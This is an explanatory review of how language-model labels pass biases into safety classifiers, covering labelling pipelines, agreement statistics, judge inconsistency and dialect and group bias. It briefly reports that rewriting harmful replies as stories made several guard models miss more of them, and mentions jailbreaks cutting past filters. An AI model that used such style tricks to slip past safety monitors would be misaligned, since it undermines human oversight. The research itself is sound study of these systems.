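# Biases that safety classifiers inherit from the language models that label their training data

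## How do a language model's labels become a safety classifier?

A safety classifier is a model that marks a text as safe or harmful. Companies that run chatbots use one, commonly called a guard model, to check users' prompts, the chatbot's replies or both, and social platforms run similar models over posts. These classifiers learn from labelled texts. For a long time people supplied the labels, but large language models (LLMs) now supply many of them. If an LLM judges texts in one dialect, or texts that mention one religion, more harshly than others, a classifier trained on its labels may do the same, in products whose operators never saw the labels.

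An LLM that decides whether a text is harmful is an LLM judge. It becomes an LLM labeller when another model is trained on its decisions. Researchers have tested the judges, trained classifiers on their labels, and audited classifiers already in use. A classifier may not inherit the biases found in its labeller, and any bias it does have may come from something other than the labels.

The first Llama Guard followed the older arrangement. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) took opening prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and generated replies with one of Meta's models. Meta's in-house red team, which attacks the company's models to find weaknesses, then labelled each prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe and recorded which category of a written policy it broke. The researchers used three quarters of the 13,997 labelled prompts and replies to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter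 model.

In their survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) describe human labelling as slow and resource-intensive, and argue that moderators cannot produce training data fast enough to keep up with new slang and coded hate speech. Labelling with a model can be much faster. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, required twelve annotators, a quality team and fortnightly training sessions to collect 86,736 judgements. For *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3, a later Meta guard model, to label about 97,000 prompts in 7.9 hours on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

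Using a language model to label harmful text can also spare people from reading most of it. Human labelers spend their working hours on threats, abuse and descriptions of self-harm. In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) warned recruits about offensive content before the recruits accepted the task.

### One text, from collection to deployment

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) reports that a safety benchmark labels the question "How can I wipe out the competition and emerge victorious?" as "unsafe", and disputes the label because the wording is figurative. Suppose this question and its label enter the pipeline described in *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which was built at the Chinese company Ant Group. The pipeline started with 1,918,565 samples from existing safety datasets, including their old labels.

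The next step is to prompt the labelling model. Inan and colleagues list four parts that such a prompt can have: the safety policy, as numbered categories that each describe what is safe and unsafe; an instruction to judge either the user's message or the reply; the conversation; and the format of the answer. Some prompts leave out the policy. The GPT-4 classification prompt that Rao and colleagues print asks whether an assistant should answer the request "according to reasonable AI assistant policies", but doesn't specify those policies, so GPT-4 has to supply them. Rao and colleagues do not state that this prompt produced their training labels. Liu and colleagues used GLM-5.1, a large Chinese language model, and required its output in a fixed order: a chain of reasoning, the intent behind the text, a risk category, and a verdict of safe, unsafe or borderline.

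If GLM-5.1 labels the question about the competition "safe", contradicting the old label, the pipeline runs the model three more times. If all three runs support the change, a human expert judges it, and the team either keeps the corrected sample or deletes it. If the runs disagree, the pipeline labels the question "borderline". Had GLM-5.1 first labeled it "unsafe", the pipeline would have kept the sample without human review, as it does whenever the old and new labels match. Experts see only proposed corrections, so filtering by consensus lets errors that GLM-5.1 shares with the old dataset into the training set without anyone at Ant Group checking them. This stage left 1,121,574 samples, which the team reduced to 811,897 when it balanced the classes.

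A smaller model then learns to reproduce the labels. For a classifier that outputs a probability of harm *p*, the usual training loss on one text is

L = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *y* is 1 for a harmful label and 0 for a safe one. If the question still carries "unsafe", the loss is −log *p*: about 2.3 when the classifier puts the chance of harm at 10%, and about 0.1 when it puts it at 90%. Training adjusts the model in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it pushes the estimate upwards for this question and for others that resemble it. The formula contains the label and nothing else about harm. Developers can also set *y* to a probability such as 0.6, a soft label, which preserves some of the labeller's doubt.

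A safety classifier outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a text counts as harmful. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also blocks more harmless ones. Llama Guard's score is the probability that the first word of its answer is "unsafe" rather than "safe". Cruz Filho and colleagues set their threshold at 0.5.

Training choices shift this balance too. Cruz Filho and colleagues gave extra weight to examples of each harm category because these are rare compared with safe text. When they trained one small model without the extra weight, the share of harmless prompts it flagged fell from 16.7% to 9.0%, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 48.7% to 26.0%. The labels were the same both times, so a classifier's tendency to flag more prompts can come from how it was trained as well as from its labels.

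In deployment, the operator blocks any text that scores above the threshold. Rao and colleagues tested their own classifier, WildGuard, as a filter on a chatbot's prompts and replies, replacing any reply it caught with a refusal. The filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safety training, from 79.8% to 2.4%. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts from zero to 0.4%. Someone whose question about the competition falls into that 0.4% sees a refusal and cannot trace it to a label.

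### Error, agreement and bias

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a judge or classifier marks harmful. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it marks safe. Measuring either rate requires reference labels, ideally from people. Cruz Filho and colleagues scored Llama Guard 3 against labels from public benchmarks. It flagged 29 of 600 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 4.8%, and marked 1,520 of 5,761 harmful ones safe, a false negative rate of 26.4%. Many papers report only F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags), so readers can't tell from it whether the errors are mostly false positives or false negatives.

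Raw agreement can flatter a labeller when harm is rare. Suppose a person marks 10 of 100 posts harmful, and a model also marks 10, but only 5 of them are the same posts. The two agree on 90 posts. Chance alone would give agreement of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ 0.44.

A model that called every post safe would also agree with the person on 90 posts, and its kappa would be 0.

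Systematic label bias means that labelling errors are more common for one group, dialect, language or culture than for another. Imagine 1,000 harmless posts in each of two dialects. A labeller that wrongly marks 100 posts in each has a false positive rate of 10% and no dialect bias. A second labeller that wrongly marks 50 in one dialect and 150 in the other has the same overall rate, and an overall audit could not tell them apart. For training they are very different. Errors scattered at random give the classifier little to learn from, whereas errors that follow a dialect follow a pattern, and finding patterns is what training does. (With 20 posts per dialect, one error against three could easily be luck.)

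A labeller can also mark too much or too little text as abusive without treating any group differently. Kath and colleagues cite work by Zhang (2025) in which some instruction-tuned models marked too little, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat, which had further training on human feedback, marked too much. These tendencies held across datasets and prompts. They are a reason to recalibrate a labeller, but they are systematic label bias only if the over- or under-marking varies with who wrote the text or whom it concerns.

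A policy that looks wrong does not by itself make a label biased. Under the policy in *Llama Guard*, when a person expresses an intention to self-harm, any reply without links to health resources counts as inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". A classifier that flags a kind reply with no link has applied this rule correctly. It would be biased if it flagged such replies more often in one dialect than in another.

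The choice of policy can move scores more than most changes to a model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes guards trained with a middle label, "controversial", which the operator can count as unsafe (the strict reading) or safe (the loose reading). The largest guard scored an F1 of 91.4 on the Aegis benchmark with the strict reading and 76.0 with the loose one. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, the same guard did better with the loose reading, scoring 82.8 against 68.9. When the labelling prompt contains no policy, as in the GPT-4 prompt above, it is hard to tell a biased label from a policy one disagrees with, because there is no written rule to check the label against.

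### Who assigned the labels?

Many later systems build on WildGuard's training set, WildGuardTrain, which holds 86,759 items. OpenAI's Moderation API, itself a classifier, labelled 1,888 prompts from real chatbot logs. GPT-4 wrote or labelled nearly everything else. It wrote the plain synthetic prompts, harmful or harmless as instructed, and an automated method turned some of them into jailbreaks. Other models generated replies, with instructions to comply or to refuse. GPT-4 then labelled the material for harm in the prompt, harm in the reply, and refusal, and the team reclassified items whose label did not match the intended one. Another 3,501 items come from a batch that GPT-4 largely wrote to cover difficult kinds of reply. The set also includes 9,491 prompts from collections that Rao and colleagues call "annotator-written", but according to the appendix, GPT-4 assigned the harm labels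 to these as well.

To check GPT-4's labels, human annotators labelled a sample of 500 items. Their majority vote matched GPT-4's label 92% of the time on harm in the prompt, 82% on harm in the reply and 95% on refusal. These raw agreement rates are averaged over the whole sample, so they don't show whether the mismatches cluster in texts by or about a particular group. The labels also differed on harm in the reply for nearly one item in five, which is a lot for the question that matters most for a chatbot's output.

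Three people labelled each of the test set's 1,725 exchanges. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers), was 0.55 for harm in the prompt and 0.50 for harm in the reply. Because people agreed only moderately, some of GPT-4's mismatches must reflect texts with no obvious answer. Rao and colleagues then ran GPT-4 on the test set and re-examined the items where it differed from the human majority. This was a sensible way to save effort, but it left any errors that the people and GPT-4 shared uncorrected. All the human labour cost $4,305, including bonuses.

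Aegis 2.0 splits the labelling between people and language models. At least three people labelled each conversation as a whole, and they agreed about 74% of the time. If the majority called a conversation safe, both its prompt and its reply received that label. If the majority called it unsafe, the prompt was labelled unsafe, but the reply might have been a polite refusal, and nobody had judged it separately. Ghosh and colleagues labelled these replies by majority vote of three models, Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma-2-27B. They also added 5,200 machine-written refusals and automatically labelled them all safe.

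The human conversation labels alone were not enough to teach a guard to judge replies well. A guard trained only on them scored an F1 of 0.51 on WildGuard's test of replies, while guards trained on the jury's labels scored about 0.76.

The training set for Qwen3Guard has more than 1.19 million samples, some labelled by people and some synthetic, in proportions that the Qwen team does not give. Several Qwen models voted on the unlabelled texts, and the combined labels reached an F1 above 0.9 on a set that people had labelled. The team then split the data in two, trained a strict and a loose model on each half, and used them to relabel the other half, marking a text "controversial" when the two models disagreed. The description contains a slip here, since it says the strict model was trained on extra safe examples, although the team had just reported that extra safe examples make a model more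 permissive. In a last round, a larger Qwen model served as a teacher and corrected the labels again. Several models from the same family may therefore have revised a text's label in turn.

### How the origin of a label gets lost

Ghosh and colleagues used WildGuard, which was trained on GPT-4's labels, to choose the jury of language models that labelled data for Aegis 2.0. They considered four models and eight prompt templates. They labelled the replies in 2,000 random samples with the finished WildGuard model, then kept the combination of jurors and template whose labels correlated best with WildGuard's. WildGuard's licence had ruled out using its labels directly.

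This connection is weaker than copying, because the jurors reached their own verdicts and people had already labelled the prompts and the safe conversations. But the procedure favoured jurors that agreed with WildGuard, even when WildGuard was wrong, so it also favoured jurors that shared any blind spot WildGuard had learned from GPT-4. *AEGIS2.0* includes a comparison table that correctly lists WildGuard's training set as not labelled by humans. The table lists Aegis 2.0's own training set as human-labelled, which is true of the conversations but not of many of the replies.

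Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard, a small, fast guard from Fastino Labs, on WildGuardTrain. They say they used its labels for prompt safety, reply safety and refusal without modification, and they describe those labels as "human-annotated". WildGuard's data section and appendix show that the labels were not human-annotated. The confusion may come from the human-labelled test set that shares WildGuard's name, or from the phrase "annotator-written", which refers to who wrote the prompts.

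Mistaking GPT-4's labels for human ones affects how the same paper treats its data and explains its results. Zaratiana and colleagues added harm categories and jailbreak types with GPT-4.1, and they caution that these labels should count as weakly supervised because a model generated them. By that standard, the main safety labels need the same caution, but the paper doesn't give it. Zaratiana and colleagues also find that GLiGuard flags innocent sentences containing words like "charge" or "punish", which they attribute to GLiGuard's sensitivity to surface cues. They may be right, but a reader who believes that people labelled the training data has no reason to ask whether GPT-4 had the same sensitivity.

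A language model's labels can also replace existing human ones. Cruz Filho and colleagues drew on 24 public datasets, including the human-labelled ToxicChat and BeaverTails, but trained on Llama Guard 3's labels and used the original ones only as a cross-check. They looked for Llama Guard 3's blind spots and found two. It missed personal information in a synthetic dataset made up entirely of such information, and it labelled as safe some prompts from two collections of deliberately harmful requests. They corrected both problems in the training data and kept the raw labels so that anyone can see what was changed.

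Newer classifiers also learn from existing safety datasets and classifiers. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes guards that learn from WildGuard's data or from Aegis 2.0, each with the help of a teacher model trained on the same dataset. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes monitors that learn to predict Llama Guard 3's verdicts from the internal activity of the chatbot being monitored, which puts their training labels a step further from any human reader.

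Language models increasingly label the benchmarks used to test safety classifiers, too. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guards on a benchmark labelled by majority vote of three language models. People intervened only when no model in the majority could support its verdict with an exact quotation from the text. A guard that has inherited a labeller's errors can score well on such a benchmark, because the models that labelled it may make the same errors. Cruz Filho and colleagues kept their labelling model away from the benchmark, reasoning that a score against that model's labels would measure only agreement with it.

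## How reliably do LLM judges recognise harm?

LLM judges recognise blatant harm well but are much less reliable on borderline cases, so measured reliability depends on which texts the researchers chose and what they asked. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that judges agreed with people 62% to 71% of the time. Two papers from 2026 report much higher agreement, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.90. Most of the gap comes from how the researchers set up the comparison.

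### Agreement with people

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, of the AI company Cohere, tested 11 models from five families as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts on five subjects: child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Several chatbots answered the prompts, and the researchers paired the answers to make 2,303 comparisons. For each pair, the judge had to pick the safer answer or declare a tie. Trained annotators did the same task.

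Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators most often, at 71%, and Cohere's own Command R and Command R Plus least often, at 62%. Agreement also varied widely by subject. It ranged from 66% to 78% on child sexual abuse material, but was below 60% for every judge on self-harm, with a low of 47%. Only 108 pairs concerned self-harm, so each judge's figure for that subject is uncertain by about plus or minus nine percentage points.

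Some of the disagreement may come from differences in instructions rather than in views of harm. The LLM judges had to declare a tie whenever two replies were equally safe. The human annotators could also declare a tie, but the researchers encouraged them to pick the higher-quality reply when both were equally safe, and to keep ties for replies that were very similar. For example, given a curt refusal and one that points the user to help, a judge following its instructions would declare a tie, while an annotator following theirs would pick the second. The annotators had also studied a detailed rubric with examples that the judges never saw. Both differences probably lower the agreement figures, by an unknown amount.

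The kappa of 0.90 comes from Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *MME-Safety*, a benchmark of harmful questions that combine text with an image. GPT-4o rated how severe the consequences would be if someone acted on each question, from no harm to lethal harm. To check these ratings, 35 people each rated 20 random samples, and GPT-4o matched their majority verdict on 94% of items. The severity levels are fairly easy to tell apart. For example, one question asks how to develop a nuclear weapon, and another asks for an improper way to make money in a bar. A guard model instead needs labels for whether a given reply is harmful. When Shi and colleagues checked GPT-4o on whether replies contained harmful content, raw agreement was almost as high, at 92%, but kappa was 0.72.

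*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 for agreement between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator. The team sent 370 harmful requests, each in five wordings, to five chatbots. Claude saw the original request and judged whether each reply gave operationally useful harmful content. The annotator then labelled 185 of the replies without seeing Claude's verdicts. The team had deliberately included extra unsafe replies in this sample.

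The study also compared Claude with GPT-4o on 250 replies. The two judges agreed 95.2% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.67. One judge called 21 replies unsafe and the other 19, so to reach 95.2% agreement they must have flagged 14 of the same replies. That is barely more than half of the 26 replies flagged by at least one judge. The rest of their agreement came from replies that both considered safe, and most of the chatbots' replies in this study were refusals, which are easy to recognise.

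### Why the figures differ so much

Comparing two replies is harder for a judge than ruling on a single reply if the two are close. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant note that their agreement figures are well below those from studies in which judges scored one reply at a time. But the format cannot be the whole explanation, because Shi and colleagues converted GPT-4o's severity scores into pairwise rankings before comparing them with people's rankings, and got a kappa of 0.85. How far apart the replies are seems to matter more than whether the judge sees one or two of them.

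Zhou and colleagues used openly harmful requests, so the judge mostly had to decide whether the chatbot had complied. By contrast, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026), in *AICompanionBench*, collected 43,851 snippets of conversation with Replika, an AI companion app, from screenshots that users had posted on Reddit. Six LLMs screened the snippets, and the researchers kept a selection of those that at least four had called unsafe. After cleaning, 2,123 conversations remained, and a human annotator considered 465 of them harmless.

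Twenty judges then sorted the conversations into eight kinds of harm or "no harm". Their false positive rates on the harmless conversations ran from 3% to 90%. Newer and larger models also made these errors. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 26% and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23%, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged only 9%. Some judges labelled a harmless role-play in which a crowd descends into violence as physical aggression. These rates should be far lower on ordinary conversation, because at least four models had already misjudged each harmless conversation in the set. They measure errors on borderline cases, where a labeller's judgement matters most. A low false positive rate doesn't prove that a judge is good. The small Qwen model with the 3% rate put only 53% of all conversations in the right category, against about 86% for GPT-4o.

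Selection can also distort results in the other direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) found that judges performed close to chance on replies to adversarial prompts. But people labelled only the replies that a first judge had flagged, so the result is weak evidence of how judges handle an ordinary mix of text.

Kappa also depends on how much of a sample is harmful. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. Its kappa is 0.92 on a sample that is half harmful. With the same error rates, its kappa falls to 0.74 when only one text in twenty is harmful, because false alarms make up a large share of the texts it flags. Zhou and colleagues had good reason to add unsafe replies to their sample, since their annotator would otherwise have seen very few, but the resulting kappa cannot be assumed to hold for chatbot traffic that is mostly harmless.

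A kappa against one annotator measures how well a judge matches that person, not whether a second person would have disagreed with both. The annotators who labelled WildGuard's test set agreed with one another only moderately. Ren and colleagues also relied on one annotator, whose first labels had a kappa of 0.59 with the most common verdict among the 20 models. The annotator then reviewed and finalised the labels with the models' predictions in view, and the study scored the judges' accuracy against these revised labels. Some of the revisions must have corrected mistakes, but others may have moved a defensible human judgement towards the models' consensus.

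Researchers define harm differently. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the definitions that researchers write into judges' prompts. One broadly defines safe text as free from harm, unethical behaviour, prejudice and illegality. Another counts a reply as unsafe only if it gives specific details that address the harmful request, so a reply that begins with "Sure" but gives no such details is safe. Two judges that applied these definitions perfectly could reach opposite verdicts on the same reply. Yang and colleagues also found that LLM judges overrated the harm of such empty replies even when the prompt told them to treat these as harmless.

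### The effect of wording and style

If a judge reacts to how a text is written, its errors will vary with style, which differs between groups of writers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this by asking judges to compare a reply with a copy that had an apology added at the front. The two were otherwise identical, including any harmful content, so the right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo had a net preference of up to 98% for the apologetic copy, compared with 83% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude 3 Haiku. Command R tended to choose the version without the apology, and Command R Plus showed almost no preference.

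The 98% figure calls for caution because the judge had no other basis for choosing in this test. In a more realistic test that compared replies from two chatbots, adding the apology to all of one chatbot's replies changed its share of wins by at most 15 percentage points. Swapping the order in which the judge saw the two replies had a larger effect, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Lengthening replies made almost no difference, and adding a fake source made some judges rate a reply as slightly less safe.

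The order of replies can't bias an LLM labeller that judges them one at a time, but an apology in the reply still can. Chatbots usually apologise when they refuse, so "I'm sorry" is a fairly good sign of a safe reply, and a judge that relies on it will agree with people most of the time. But it will mislabel a reply that apologises and then complies. We therefore can't tell which judges rely on apologies from how often they agree with people. Command R Plus had the joint lowest agreement and the weakest reaction to apologies, while GPT-4 Turbo had middling agreement and the strongest reaction.

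In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had an LLM rewrite 100 chatbot replies in full, each in three styles: a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A majority of three people had labelled half of the original replies harmful. When people labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels, the two sets of labels matched on at least 99% of them, so the change of style had almost no effect on whether people judged a reply harmful.

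The four judges were all models trained to detect harmful text. For the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the false negative rate rose from 12% on the original replies to 36% on the stories. Google's ShieldGemma went from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard from 2% to 12%. All three also flagged fewer harmless replies in story form, so the narrative style seems to have pushed their verdicts towards "safe". Llama Guard 3 moved the opposite way, and its false positive rate rose from 12% to 18%. News style raised the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate by 12 percentage points but had little effect on the other judges. Bulleted lists had little effect on any of them.

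The set has 50 harmful replies and the largest jump amounts to 12 of them, so the exact sizes of the jumps are uncertain. The result is more convincing than the sample size suggests, because the human labels rule out the possibility that the rewriting had removed the harm. These results concern guard models, and a general-purpose LLM with a long prompt may behave differently. They still matter for labelling, because developers use guard models as labellers, as Cruz Filho and colleagues did with Llama Guard 3.

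### Do judges agree with themselves and with each other?

GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its choices when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran it again with the randomness setting at zero, which should make a model give the same answer every time. Llama 3 70B changed 4.2% and GPT-4o 3.1%, while one Mistral model changed none. The researchers trace this partly to the servers, which group incoming requests differently on each run and so introduce tiny numerical differences. These can change only choices that were already close. For a labeller this is mostly random noise, which tends to cancel out over thousands of texts. In the repeated runs, the share of comparisons that each chatbot won moved by less than one percentage point.

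Judges face a tougher test when the wording of an answer changes. For *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 356 requests. Some asked for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as credit scores, visas and hiring, and the rest concerned violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. The team machine-translated all the answers into five languages and had the advice answers rewritten in ten ways, for instance more formally or with the verdict first. Six judges then marked, yes or no, whether each answer was a refusal, was safe, was helpful, included an explanation, carried warnings and took account of cultural cues.

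Vishnubhotla and colleagues collected no human labels, so their study measures consistency and cannot show which judge was right. They report Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and uses the same scale, but works for any number of labellers.

On advice, pairs of judges gave the same safety verdict 74% to 79% of the time, depending on the language, and alpha was slightly below zero in every language. (The published advice results for French and Farsi are identical except for the language name, which looks like a copying error.) On the violence set, judges matched on about 90% of safety verdicts, with an alpha between 0.42 and 0.61. They agreed more on whether the answer was a refusal, with an alpha of about 0.9. Judges can recognise a refusal from the words of the reply, but deciding whether a credit estimate is safe requires a view about what chatbots should do.

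Most of the judges agreed with each other because they called nearly every piece of advice safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of it unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. The disagreement was more about whether a model should give this kind of advice at all, which the prompt didn't specify, than about any particular answer. A classifier trained on Haiku's labels would learn to flag a whole class of replies that a classifier trained on another judge's labels would allow.

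Consistency within one judge can also mislead, because a model could achieve it by ignoring the text. GPT-4o mini, which had also written the advice answers, scored perfectly for self-agreement by giving every answer the same safety verdict in all six languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less consistent. Its safety verdicts on rewritten versions of the same answer matched 78% of the time, with an alpha of 0.34. In one case it marked the Hindi translation of an answer unsafe for lacking a warning, but marked the English original safe even though it lacked the same warning.

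### Disagreement depends on the group

Comparisons between judges are most relevant to systematic label bias when they vary only the group a text is about. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran seven moderation systems on about 1.3 million artificial sentences. The systems were four general LLMs (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), the dedicated moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity scorer.

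The researchers built each hateful sentence from a template: "all" or "some", the name of one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase, and sometimes a call to act on it. Every group appeared with every phrase, so if a system scored two groups differently on average, the difference had to come from the name of the group.

The systems differed widely in how severely they scored the hateful sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's moderation service gave them an average score of 0.94, while Perspective gave them 0.51. The systems also differed more about some groups than others. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.19 for groups defined by sexual orientation, 0.22 for gender and 0.23 for race, but 0.31 for level of education and for interest groups such as animal rights activists. The systems' average scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.97 for hateful sentences about Christians, and from 0.42 to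 0.94 for those about "woke people".

Part of this pattern arises because scores near the top of a scale have less room to spread, and sentences about sexual orientation averaged 0.82. Another part comes from how hate speech is defined. Fasching and Lelkes define it as disparaging people for protected characteristics such as race or religion, but they left any definition out of the LLMs' prompt to see how each model interpreted the term. A system that gives a low score to an insult against animal rights activists may therefore be applying a narrow rule correctly. This explanation is less plausible for low scores on insults against Christians, since almost every list of protected characteristics includes religion.

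Scores from different systems also don't mean the same thing, since one system may report its confidence that a sentence is hateful and another how hateful it is. Fasching and Lelkes therefore estimated the score at which each system switched its verdict to "hate speech", leaving out Perspective because it gives no verdict. The two moderation services appeared to use one cut-off for every group, 0.40 at OpenAI and 0.63 at Mistral. For the general LLMs, the cut-off varied by group. Mistral Large switched at about 0.4 for Christians and about 0.5 for Asians. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o classified nearly every sentence containing certain slurs as hate speech, whatever score they had given it. Training a classifier on an LLM's yes-or-no verdicts may therefore pass on different group differences than training it on the same LLM's scores. A uniform cut-off doesn't remove group differences, because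 the scores themselves vary by group.

The systems disagreed even more about the harmless sentences. On positive sentences without slurs, most systems averaged below 0.02, while Mistral's service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.03 or less. For sentences that called people "great" but referred to them with an anti-Black slur, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.86 to almost 1, and those of OpenAI's service from 0.02 to 0.14. Claude scored these sentences according to the slur and OpenAI's service according to the friendly wording around it, and either approach could be right under some written policy.

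Template sentences leave out irony, coded language and context, and Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, so its averages are less dependable than the others. The data also lack human labels for comparison, so they cannot yet show which system errs on which group. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems' results with people's perceptions of hate speech. The existing data do show that the choice of labeller affects how readily an attack on a given group is labelled as hate.

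### A high kappa can hide a gap between groups

A developer might hope that strong agreement with people rules out large group differences. It doesn't, if one group supplies only a small part of the sample. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 posts, 900 in Standard American English (SAE) and 100 in African American English (AAE). In both dialects 20% of the posts are harmful. The judge finds every harmful post, but it also flags some harmless ones:

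| Posts | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless but flagged | False positive rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE (900) | 180 | 720 | 14 | 1.9% | 0.95 |
| AAE (100) | 20 | 80 | 16 | 20% | 0.62 |
| All (1,000) | 200 | 800 | 30 | 3.8% | 0.91 |

The judge is wrong about 30 posts in 1,000, so it agrees with people 97% of the time. It flags 230 posts and people flag 200, so chance alone would give about 66% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.91, higher than both headline figures from 2026. Yet the judge is about ten times as likely to flag a harmless post in AAE as one in SAE.

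Kappa doesn't show this gap because it counts every error equally, whoever wrote the post. Zhou and colleagues calculated kappa separately for each language in their sample, and doing the same for each dialect would reveal the gap here. That requires knowing the dialect of each post and having enough posts in each dialect. In a sample of 185 with the same mix, about 15 would be harmless posts in AAE, and the judge would wrongly flag about three of them, too few to rule out chance.

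The labels look worse as training data for a classifier. Of the 194 SAE posts that the judge marks harmful, 14 (7%) are actually harmless, compared with 16 of the 36 AAE posts (44%).

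## Does a text get a harsher label when it signals race, dialect or gender?

LLMs tend to rate the same message as more toxic in African American English than in Standard American English. Swapping names that suggest different racial groups has much smaller effects, though researchers have mostly measured these on questions other than harm. The few gender tests that come close to harm labelling show no consistent direction of bias. Most of this evidence comes from matched-pair tests, which can find the kind of gap in the table above without human labels.

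### How a matched-pair test works

To test whether an identity cue changes the label, a researcher makes a second version of a text that differs only in that cue and asks the judge to label both. The cue may be a name, a dialect or the group that the text mentions. For example, "I ain't got no time for this" and "I don't have any time for this" express the same complaint. If the safety policy makes no exception for dialect, both sentences should get the same label, so a judge that labels one harmful and the other safe has mislabeled one of them.

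When the two versions get different labels, the test can't show whether the judge is too harsh on AAE or too lenient on SAE. A judge that wrongly flags both versions also passes. Human labels can help identify these errors. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024), LLMs rated the toxicity of human-labelled statements in several dialects, so the study could compare the LLMs' ratings both across dialects and with human ratings.

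For yes-or-no labels, the gap is the share of AAE versions that the judge marks harmful minus the share of SAE versions. Suppose a judge labels 100 pairs, marking only the AAE version harmful in 12 and only the SAE version harmful in 3. The label changes in 15 pairs, but the gap is (12 − 3) / 100 = 0.09. Random inconsistency raises the count of changed labels but mostly cancels out of the gap.

It is hard to change one cue in a text without changing others. Compared with "Madison", the name "Hattie" suggests an older person as well as a Black one. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of LLMs that set priorities for emergency patients, includes a control that replaces "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", another Black woman's name, to measure how much a new name matters when race and gender stay the same.

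### Small effects of names, larger effects of dialect

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested whether names and dialect affect the labels that 19 models give a text. The models came from nine organisations and included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. The two experiments produced about 4.15 million usable answers.

For the names experiment, Törnberg inserted first names into 211 short self-introductions, such as "Hi, I'm {NAME}. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Each pair compared an Arab, Asian, Black or Hispanic name with a White name of the same gender. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, including whether they were intelligent, lazy or aggressive.

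The dialect experiment used 35 pairs of texts: 15 self-introductions and 20 short messages that expressed confrontation or frustration. Törnberg wrote each text in SAE, then rewrote it in AAE with the same content, using nine documented features of the dialect. These included "ain't", "gon'" for the future, and negative concord, in which two or more negatives express a single negation. The models answered 14 of the earlier questions about the introductions, but judged the messages only for toxicity and anger.

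The table gives some of the results. A positive gap means the models answered yes more often for the minority name or the AAE text.

| Cue | Question | Average gap | Models with a gap in this direction | Models with a statistically significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black name | Aggressive? | +0.012 | 18 of 19 | 1 |
| Black name | Self-disciplined? | −0.060 | 18 of 19 | 7 |
| Arab name | Hireable? | +0.076 | 19 of 19 | 12 |
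| AAE | Toxic? | +0.091 | 18 of 19 | not reported |
| AAE | Angry? | +0.153 | 19 of 19 | 9 |
| AAE | Hireable? | −0.305 | 19 of 19 | 14 |
| AAE | Professional tone? | −0.774 | 19 of 19 | 19 |

Most of the name effects are a few hundredths. A gap of 0.012 means one extra "aggressive" label in about 80 texts. Törnberg ran 2,964 tests, one for each combination of model, question and minority group, and 116 (4%) were significant after correction for multiple testing.

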